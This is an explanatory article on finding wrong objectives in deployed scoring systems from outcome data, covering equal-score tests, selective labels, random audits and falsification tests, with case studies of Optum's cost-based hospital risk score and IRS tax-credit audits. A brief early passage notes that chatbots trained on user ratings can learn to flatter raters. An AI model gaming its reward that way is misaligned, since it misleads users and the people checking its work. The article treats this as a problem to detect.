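# Finding wrong objectives in deployed AI systems from outcome data

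## How a wrong objective shows up in outcomes

An automated system's objective is misspecified when what it predicts, ranks by or maximises differs from what the people responsible for it want it to serve, and the difference changes what the system does. Such a system can work as designed and do well in every test its engineers set while directing help or suspicion at the wrong cases. A widely used American hospital score ranked patients by expected medical costs, although the hospitals wanted to find the sickest. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes other cases. Developers trained an admissions algorithm for St George's Medical School in London on past admissions decisions. It screened out women and racial minorities as a result, and the school gave it up. The British Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims.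 Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department looked for inaccurate claims instead, and so counted honest mistakes along with lies.

The operator, meaning the firm or agency that builds or runs such a system, may see nothing wrong in its own figures. People, frequently outsiders, have often discovered these faults only later, by comparing the system's scores with outcome data. Outcome data are records of what happened to people or tasks after the system acted, collected independently of the system's objective.

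Suppose a school district has money for extra reading lessons and wants to give them to the pupils who have the most trouble reading. That is its intended goal. The district doesn't record how much trouble pupils have reading, so it needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. It chooses whether a teacher refers the pupil for extra help. Developers then train a model to predict next year's referrals from this year's marks and attendance. Referral is the model's target variable, or target, the recorded quantity that the developers train it to predict.

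Developers also train chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor) to raise a score called a reward, such as user ratings or passed tests. A target is already in the records when training starts, but a reward depends on what the model does. Training therefore strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including unwanted behaviour such as flattering the users who give the ratings. Here, "objective" covers both targets and rewards.

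### Why accuracy checks miss a wrong target

Developers normally test a predictive model on records they set aside before training (held-out data) and count how often its predictions match the recorded target. In the school district, this test measures how well the model predicts referrals. If teachers overlook certain pupils, the model that most closely reproduces their oversights scores highest.

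Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, trace the blind spot to two steps in building a model. In the measurement step, developers decide how to estimate the intended outcome (Y*) from the records they have. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that estimate. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because Y* itself is in no dataset. Many developers take the measurement step without noticing it. When they use referral as the label, for example, they assume that it is the same thing as reading difficulty. Such assumptions are common in research too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with a predictive model, and 66 had designs that treated the recorded label as equivalent to the outcome of interest.

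One recommended remedy is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly, then list whatever would still worry them. For the school district, the list would start with the pupils teachers never refer.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of the proxy while worsening its predictions of the real outcome. If the model is linear in the added input, this must happen when, with the other inputs held fixed, the input correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the real outcome, or the reverse. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Under heavy policing, it takes fewer offences to build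 up the same record, so this person has probably offended less, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

The researchers tried this on 25,918 felony cases from one US county. The re-arrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the offences because nobody has a record of all the crimes people commit. The model without neighbourhood predicted the simulated offences better than the model with it whenever they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas offend less. Arrest data don't show whether that assumption holds in the county.

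### The equal-score test

To find a wrong target, an investigator needs a measure of the real outcome and a way to hold the score constant. The equal-score test compares real outcomes among cases that the system scored the same. Suppose the school district gives every pupil a reading test that played no part in the model's training, and an investigator picks the 2,000 pupils with a score of 0.30.

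| Pupils with a score of 0.30 | Number | Teacher referred them (recorded target) | Failed the reading test (real outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In small classes | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 320 (32%) |
| In large classes | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 480 (48%) |

The model would pass an accuracy check, because it gave each pupil a 30% chance of a referral and teachers referred 30% of pupils in both small and large classes. But pupils in large classes failed the reading test 50% more often than pupils in small classes with the same predicted chance of referral. If every referred pupil was a poor reader, teachers with small classes noticed 300 of 320 poor readers, while teachers with large classes noticed 300 of 480. If the district offers lessons to everyone above a fixed score, the large classes will contain more poor readers who just miss the cut-off.

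In symbols, let S be the score, G the group and Y* the intended outcome. The system passes if

E[Y* | S = s, G = a] = E[Y* | S = s, G = b]

for every score s and every pair of groups a and b. The expression E[Y* | …] stands for the average of Y* among the cases that fit the description after the bar. In the table the two sides are 0.32 and 0.48.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) calls this condition "sufficiency" and uses it to define a biased proxy. In that definition, S is the best possible prediction of the proxy from all the inputs, including group membership, so if real outcomes still differ between groups at equal scores, the cause must be the proxy rather than bad modelling. An investigator in the field has only the operator's model, which may be far from the best possible. It therefore makes sense to compare groups at equal scores on both the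 recorded target and the real outcome. If they match on the target but differ on the outcome, as in the table, that suggests the target is the problem.

The harder problem is measuring Y*. A reading test is itself a proxy, though a better one. Mhasawade and colleagues worked out when such a substitute is good enough. It must be unbiased, which here means that class size makes no difference to the test results of pupils who read equally well. If the intended outcome also causes the substitute, as poor reading causes poor test results, a gap in the substitute implies a gap in the intended outcome. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because noise can hide one. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, they trained a model on a biased proxy. The model passed when they checked it against that same proxy, but failed against the true outcome and two unbiased substitutes. The gap was smaller on the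 noisier substitute. They consider it an open question whether anyone can detect a biased proxy without at least one unbiased substitute.

The test also depends on the choice of groups. It will miss a target that is equally wrong for everybody, or one whose errors differ only between groups nobody thought to compare. The groups can be regions, age bands or types of case as well as races or sexes. For an AI model in training, the cases are answers or finished tasks, and the reward replaces the score. If flattering and blunt answers earn the same ratings, but an independent check finds far more errors in the flattering ones, the ratings depend on something other than correctness.

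### Selective labels and random audits

The district in the table tested every pupil, but most operators look closely only at the cases their system picked out. This creates the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that the system or its users chose to act on.

Now suppose there is no general reading test. The district has 10,000 pupils and sends a specialist to the 500 with the highest scores, and the specialist finds serious reading difficulty in 200 of them. The hit rate is 40%, but how good the system is also depends on how many of the other 9,500 pupils, whom nobody examined, have serious difficulty.

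| | If 1% of the unchecked pupils struggle | If 20% of the unchecked pupils struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling pupils among the 500 checked | 200 | 200 |
| Struggling pupils among the 9,500 unchecked | 95 | 1,900 |
| Share of all struggling pupils that the system found | 68% | about 10% |
| Expected finds in a random audit of 500 | about 15 | 105 |

The district's records would be the same in both columns, but a random audit, which thoroughly checks cases picked by chance regardless of their scores, can distinguish them. Among 500 pupils chosen at random, about 25 will come from the top-scoring 500 and about 475 from the rest, in proportion to the size of each group. Chance will move the count by about 7 pupils either way in the left column and 18 in the right, which is too little to confuse the two situations.

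A lottery works because a pupil's chance of being checked doesn't depend on their score. Audited pupils with a given score in a given group therefore have the same expected outcome as all pupils with that score in that group, which is what the equal-score test compares. The US tax agency audits a sample of returns on this principle. Auditors learn little about high scorers, however, if an audit of 500 pupils includes only 25 of them. They can sample some score bands more heavily than others, as long as they draw by lot within each band and weight the results accordingly.

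*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with the formal treatment of the selective labels problem in machine learning, in 2017. It also points to a closely related problem that medical statisticians described in 1983 as verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong because doctors establish the true diagnosis only in selected patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in criminal justice, when a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can learn whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime, which are the outcomes the risk tools predict.

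D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem of missing outcomes as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When the model rejected applicants whom loan officers had approved, repayment records could show whether the model was right. When it approved applicants whom the officers had refused, there were no repayment records because no loan had been made. Uncertainty about the model grows in proportion to the share of applicants in this second group. A randomised trial removes only part of this uncertainty. D'Amour discusses a design by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some officers decide with AI advice and others without. The trial can measure the difference in how well the two groups of officers sort borrowers, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on how well the AI would do alone.

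Many standard corrections for unrepresentative samples give extra weight to the kinds of case that are underrepresented. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail on selective labels, even when the records contain everything relevant. The school example suggests one reason. Pupils below the cut-off had no chance of being checked, so the sample contains no such cases to give extra weight to. Retraining on the checked cases can be even worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker who learns only from accepted cases ends up arbitrarily far from the right model.

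Selective labels are one of five sources of what Guerdan and colleagues call target variable bias, a systematic difference between the outcome that decision-makers care about and its recorded stand-in. Outcome measurement error is the mismatch between referrals and reading difficulty, and it can occur anywhere. The remaining sources matter only where the decision affects the outcome:

- Intervention effects. The lessons work, so a pupil whom the model rightly flagged reads well a year later and looks like a false alarm.
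- Selection bias. Earlier decisions favoured some kinds of people, who are now over-represented in the data.
- Confounding. Staff acted on something outside the records, such as a phone call with a parent, that also bears on how the pupil will do.

These sources can compound one another. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, a second paper by Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), re-analysed data from the hospital cost score. The cost proxy had a false positive rate of 64% among patients enrolled in the care programme and 37% among the others. This difference is consistent with closer supervision adding costs of its own. A random audit solves the problem of who gets checked, but the auditors still have to measure the intended outcome instead of the proxy, and do so before the system's decisions have altered it.

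Collecting full outcome data for everyone is often too expensive. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose that investigators obtain the true outcome for a subset, even one too small to train a model on. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* likewise recommends examining part of the health records more closely, arguing that observational data alone cannot separate biased labels from real differences between groups.

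### Coston's falsification test

Sometimes an investigator has no good measure of the intended outcome but suspects what the system is predicting instead. Coston devised a statistical test for this situation, which developers can also run before deployment. It borrows two ideas from psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. Discriminant validity, one component of construct validity, requires that the instrument not measure something else. For example, a depression questionnaire should not be a better measure of anxiety than of depression, since the two often occur together and may need different treatment.

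Some correlation with the wrong thing is unavoidable, so Coston's criterion is relative. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the intended goal, and one impermissible outcome, which the system ought not to be predicting. All of them are yes-or-no variables.
2. Using data kept apart for the purpose, the analyst fits a separate formula for each outcome that converts the system's score into a probability. This step, Platt scaling, puts the predictions on a common scale and brings out whatever information the score carries about each outcome.
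3. For every case in the evaluation data, the analyst computes the loss, or size of the prediction error, on each outcome. A common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened.
4. The system has discriminant validity, in Coston's sense, if E[loss on the impermissible outcome] > E[loss on permissible outcome j] for every j. The test starts from the opposite assumption, that the system predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as one of the permissible ones.
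5. With a single permissible outcome, the analyst applies a standard test (Wilcoxon's signed-rank test) to the differences in loss. With several, the analyst ranks the losses within each case, averages the rank of the impermissible outcome, and reshuffles the losses within cases many times to see how often chance produces an average that high.
6. If chance would rarely do so, the system passes. Any other result is inconclusive, since the sample may simply have been too small.

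An analyst who tests several models or suspected outcomes must also use a stricter threshold, because more tests make it more likely that one passes by chance.

Coston's main illustration uses records of American law students. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. It failed for race, coded as white or non-white, which it predicted better than all three outcomes for 91% of students. A version trained to remove information about race also failed.

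Part of the race result arises because 93% of the students in these data were white. A score with no information about race can still predict a 93% chance of being white for everyone, with an average log loss of about 0.25. For an evenly split outcome, such as above-median grades, an equally uninformative score has a log loss of 0.69. Platt scaling does not remove this advantage. A check in Coston's appendix illustrates the effect. The model also failed for high family income, a category with about 8% of the applicants, although it hardly predicted income (its AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting).

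For race, the AUC is the better evidence because it does not depend on how common a category is. The AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, which the developers had trained the model to predict. The failure of the version with race removed is harder to interpret. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, and the unequal group sizes alone may explain the result.

The method has other built-in limits. It handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and someone has to name the suspected wrong outcome in advance. Passing the test also doesn't show that the permissible outcomes are the right ones. Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, on data from Broward County in Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The score did not pass for being under 25 or for race, though it narrowly missed for race (a p-value of 0.0255 against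 a threshold of 0.025). Re-arrest would have been a doubtful measure of crime even if the score had passed. The data also left out defendants whom judges had kept in jail, so selective labels affected this test too.

### Inaccuracy, changed conditions and disputed goals

Bad outcomes can have causes other than a wrong objective, and the remedies differ. An inaccurate model predicts its own target poorly. If teachers refer 45% of the pupils to whom the model gave a 30% chance of referral, an ordinary check on held-out data will expose the error, and more data or a better model may fix it. Those remedies don't help when the target itself is wrong. In that case, Coston argues, developers should reconsider how they formulated the problem, and even whether the task suits prediction.

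Conditions can also change after deployment. If the district adopts a new curriculum, last year's link between marks and referrals may no longer hold, and the model's accuracy on referrals will fall from that date. A target that was wrong from the start produces a gap in the first year's data, so comparing results by date usually distinguishes the two problems. Some changes, however, can make a sound target wrong. If the district started paying schools for each referral, teachers might refer pupils who read perfectly well. Retraining would restore the model's accuracy on referrals but would not fix the target.

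A contested policy choice is different because people disagree about the goal itself. Suppose the district in the table above says it wanted to find the pupils who would gain most from the lessons, not the worst readers. Then reading difficulty is not Y*, and the gap between small and large classes does not prove an error. Real bail decisions raise the same problem. Guerdan and colleagues cite Green and Chen's argument that better risk predictions need not improve policy if they leave out the defendant's liberty. Outcome data cannot determine how much that liberty is worth. An investigator therefore has to establish the goal before comparing outcomes, preferably from the operator's own contract, manual or governing statute. Without such a statement, the operator can always answer that the score had another purpose.

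## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care management programmes for people with complex chronic illness. Patients get extra primary care appointments and help from specially trained nurses, so that staff can catch problems before they become emergencies. The programmes are expensive, and hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. One of the leading products was Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. In 2019 more than 50 organisations used it, according to American Patient's *Racial Bias in Hospitals Linked to UnitedHeath Group’s Algorithm*.

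Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They did not name the product, but journalists soon identified it. The disparity arose because the software used a year of each patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the following year, rather than their health. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race.

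### Why cost seemed a reasonable target

Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients who would gain most from the programme. This requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the extra care, which is difficult. Hospitals therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain most, and developers assumed that the patients with the highest future costs had the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues tested only the second assumption. If the first is wrong, even a perfect ranking by illness could miss the patients who would gain most.

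Cost was convenient to predict. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that it sums up a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. Hospitals also had a financial reason to predict it, because newer contracts with insurers made them bear some of the risk of high spending. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used scoring products, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies also built similar models.

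### Access through a customer

Vendors rarely let outsiders examine products like Impact Pro, so researchers have usually had to infer how they work from their effects. Obermeyer and colleagues instead got access through a customer, a large academic hospital that had bought the software and already held its scores for thousands of patients. Obermeyer said in Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* that the health system let him use the software and data without charge, with approval from its ethics board. The researchers had no contact with Optum until they finished the analysis, and they signed no confidentiality agreement. Researchers later studied a sepsis alarm through a customer too.

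The hospital could supply each patient's risk score, insurance claims and medical record, which included diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Without the medical records, the software would have looked fair or even generous to Black patients. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for white patients, and they made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the group with the highest scores. The claims would not have revealed a problem either, because the cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both races. But the medical records showed that Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2, a far larger difference than the scores suggested.

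### Equal scores, unequal illness

The sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts gave the hospital a financial stake in their costs. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider the programme.

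Obermeyer and colleagues ran the equal-score test twice, once on illness and once on cost.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Medical costs in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs in the predicted year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Costs differed by only 3% to 4%. The software was therefore predicting cost about equally well for both races, and the gap in illness came from choosing cost as the target.

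Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical studies, the researchers estimated that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap to a 30% difference.

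These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of illness. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). Missed diagnoses would probably hide some of the gap, so it may be larger than measured. Selective labels were less of a problem here than in most of the cases that follow, because the hospital kept medical records on its patients whatever their scores. The programme could have distorted the comparison by improving the health of enrolled patients, but they accounted for only 1.3% of the observations, and several checks by the researchers ruled out a large effect.

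Cost was a poor proxy for illness because the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally ill white patients. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific conditions were the same. More of their spending went on emergency visits and dialysis, and less on specialists and inpatient surgery. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. They also suggest that relations with doctors play a part. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced all of these differences.

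### What a different target would change

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation. The researchers compared a white patient above the 97th percentile of risk scores, the cutoff for automatic enrolment, with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. These swaps raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

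The simulation's 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap's size than as a forecast of what a repaired score would do, so Massive Science's report that the group "should have been" 47% Black is too strong. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the software was trying to predict, which nobody knows in advance. They also only replaced white patients with Black ones, whereas a hospital that ranked everyone by illness would also admit sicker white patients from below the cut-off.

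The researchers' second experiment is more useful for such a forecast. They trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data, using the same method for each, leaving out race, and changing only the target. The first model predicted total costs, as Impact Pro did. The second predicted avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers then used the remaining third to examine the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

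| Training target | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of avoidable costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also accounted for 41% more of the chronic illness and 27% less of the total spending. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies loses little from the change, because the top group's share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%. If the hospital mainly wants to save money, total cost is still a doubtful target. Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that these programmes don't reduce spending overall,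 because they prevent some crises but increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital hoping for savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs.

A developer would not have noticed any of this from the models' overall performance. Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and the researchers thought each of the three targets was a defensible measure of who would benefit.

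### Why more inputs can make matters worse

A developer who learns that a score misses sick patients may give the model more data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose theorem on arrests and neighbourhoods appeared in the previous section, also examined this response in the hospital case, and their proof shows where the harm comes from.

Let Y be the real outcome. Let Ŷ_X be the best prediction of the proxy from some inputs X, and Ŷ_XZ the best prediction after the developer adds another input, Z. The change in average squared error on the real outcome works out as

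E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = E[Var(Ŷ_XZ | X)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)].

A positive result means that the new input made the predictions worse. The variance term measures how much the new input spreads out the predictions for people who previously looked identical to the model. The covariance term measures how closely that spread follows the real outcome. When the target is the real outcome, the average covariance equals the average variance, so the right-hand side cannot be positive and the new input cannot make the predictions worse. This is the usual argument for using all available data. With a wrong target, the two averages can differ, and the new input makes the predictions worse whenever the average covariance is less than half the average variance. The theorem covers zero or negative covariance, but the formula shows that an input with a weak positive link to the real outcome can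 also make the predictions worse.

Past spending may be an input of this kind. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one spent $20,000 last year and the other spent $8,000 because the second lives far from a specialist and can't easily take time off work. A model that uses past spending will give the first patient a higher score. That is probably right as a forecast of cost, but it may be wrong as a forecast of illness, since the second patient is at least as likely to get worse.

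Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset built to reproduce the statistical patterns of the real records, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of those records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used 150 inputs covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 on current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients.

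The experiment is limited evidence about Impact Pro, which did not use race. The researchers also removed past costs and demographic details together, so the result doesn't establish which of them caused the harm. At least one other vendor, Milliman (2020), had already left prior costs out of its MARA risk models, which it said was to avoid inflating the scores of patients who had been overtreated because of poor care. Leaving out an input is a partial remedy, useful mainly when nobody can obtain a better target, and Obermeyer's hospital already had a better target in its medical records.

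### Optum's reply and the joint repair

After completing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum. The company repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. It calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum therefore already held data that could have revealed the problem. It had little reason to check, because its customers were interested in cost and the industry usually judged products by how accurately they predicted cost.

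The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because only the target had changed, this is strong evidence that it had caused most of the gap. The result is weaker evidence about care, because they calculated the scores on existing records, and a target that included health would be expected to improve a measure of health. Whether more sick patients would enter a programme also depends on how hospitals and doctors use the scores.

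Publicly, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It argued that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information intended for choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. But in the study, 19.2% of the patients the hospital enrolled were Black, little more than the 18.3% expected if staff had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Whatever the doctors added therefore corrected little of the gap. The comparison does not isolate their judgement, however, because practical rules, such as which clinics took part, also affected enrolment.

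UnitedHealth's other defence was that the model worked as designed. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quotes the company's statement that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." In 2020 an Optum spokesman wrote in an email to Undark, which first published the Massive Science story, that the study had "grossly mischaracterized" the product based on one health system's incorrect use of it. He described the recommended use as modelling future costs. That description is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statement that the cost model was among the information intended for selecting patients.

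Obermeyer agreed that the software predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients, but he rejected the idea that a single hospital had misused it, since "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk". The Society of Actuaries' comparison supports his claim that the approach was common. But Optum's defence does point to a real division of responsibility. A vendor can sell an accurate cost forecast, a hospital can treat it as a measure of need, and neither may feel obliged to check whether predicted cost matches need.

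### Regulators and the use of cost since 2019

Within days, on October 25, 2019, the heads of New York State's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. This put the burden of proof on the company, which had the national data. The demand also covered any other analytics program the company used that had the same effect. The regulators called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

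It is unclear whether the repaired target ever reached hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working unpaid with Optum on an improved predictor, which they hoped to include in a future version of the score. That November, Awesome Capital (2019) reported that Optum had not commented on whether it would adopt their changes.

Cost prediction remained common. Andriola, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Machine Learning Algorithm for Creating Risk-Adjusted Payment Formulas*, describe models that predict health spending as "widely used to manage and pay for health care", despite well-documented deficiencies. An insurer that needs to set aside enough money for next year's bills has good reason to predict cost, even if some patients' bills are low because they can't get care, but a hospital choosing patients for extra nursing does not. Their description covers both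 uses, so it doesn't show how many hospitals in 2025 or 2026 still used predicted cost to decide who got help.

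## Tax audits aimed at one kind of underpayment

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, doesn't ask taxpayers for their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) estimates from 2014 tax returns that the agency still audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose because the agency's main audit programme for low-income workers looked for overclaimed tax credits rather than all unpaid tax. Unlike medical costs in the hospital score, overclaimed credits are something the IRS does want to stop, so it is harder to say whether its objective was an error or a policy.

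### How the IRS chose whom to audit

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the pay of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference. For 2014 it was worth up to $496 to a worker without children and up to $6,143 to one with three or more. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year, and a tax return alone doesn't prove either.

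The IRS selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited for 2014 through a programme called the Dependent Database. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the selection worked. The programme first applied a set of rules to each return and compared it with outside records, chiefly child support orders and a register linking children to their parents. A second model then scored the flagged returns, drawing on past audits and using 44 rules to predict whether an audit would change a return. The IRS audited the highest-scoring returns first until it had filled its planned workload, and no examiner reviewed the selections.

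According to public government documents, the programme's purpose is to find taxpayers who do not qualify for refundable credits. Suppose one claimant wrongly claims a nephew and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides $60,000 of business income, and so receives $2,000 too much in credits and avoids $12,000 of tax. The programme's objective ranks the first claimant higher, although the second owes more than four times as much.

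The IRS judged the programme mainly by its "no-change rate", the share of audits that didn't change the return. It treated a low rate as a sign that it was auditing the right people. But the IRS conducts nearly all EITC audits by mail, and when a taxpayer doesn't reply, it generally disallows the claim and counts the audit as a change. Between 25% and 36% of the programme's audits ended this way in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. GAO warned that the agency might therefore be selecting people who don't answer letters rather than people who broke the rules. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Officials answered that earlier research had not suggested that many of the claimants who didn't reply were eligible, and that counting a missing reply as an error overstated noncompliance by a similar amount for Black taxpayers and others.

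### Access to the tax records

Academics from Stanford and three other universities wrote the study with one researcher from the IRS and one from the Treasury, its parent department. Jacob Goldin, one of the two supervising authors, was affiliated with both Stanford and the Treasury when he worked with Black, Elzayn and colleagues on an earlier audit study, *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). The team had anonymised records of about 148 million returns for 2014 and the results of 780,627 ordinary audits. Treasury economists did the steps that required names and addresses, and gave the rest of the team anonymised results.

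The IRS also told members of the team how it selected returns, but its policy barred them from publishing anything that could help a taxpayer avoid an audit, such as which features of a return make one more likely. The Treasury reviewed the results before publication to enforce this policy and taxpayer privacy laws. Readers therefore cannot inspect the IRS's model, and much of the evidence about its objective comes from models the researchers built.

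### Estimating the gap without data on race

The team estimated the probability b that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and the racial make-up of their immediate neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first method weights each taxpayer by b to calculate the Black audit rate and by 1 − b to calculate the non-Black rate, then compares the two. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against b and uses its slope as the estimate.

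Let D be the true gap, let Y be 1 for an audited return and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise. With large samples, the two estimates approach

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

slope estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The weighted estimate is too low if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same b. The slope estimate is too high if taxpayers with a higher b face more audits than others of the same race. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked both conditions on about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For taxpayers who did not claim the EITC, the researchers could not confirm that the slope estimate was an upper limit.

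The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of the rest. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than other people, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown. Between 70% and 73% of the gap arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. Other breakdowns put that share between 32% and 83%. Among people who did not claim the credit, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

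### What the random audits revealed

A gap in audit rates might reflect a gap in unpaid tax. Ordinary audits cannot settle this because they reveal underpayment only on the returns the IRS chose to audit, a problem known as selective labels. But the IRS also runs the National Research Program, which draws a random sample of returns, taking more from some types of taxpayer than others, and has examiners check them almost line by line. It audited roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year, and the researchers pooled 71,878 from 2010 to 2014.

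With these audits they could turn the equal-score test around and compare audit rates among claimants who had underreported the same amount of tax. Bayes' rule gives the rate for each race as

P(audit | race, amount) = P(amount | audit, race) × P(audit | race) / P(amount | race).

The top line comes from the ordinary audits and the estimated audit rates. The bottom one can come only from the random audits, because it describes all claimants, including those the IRS would never have selected. Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but within every band of underreporting, the IRS audited them at a higher rate than other claimants.

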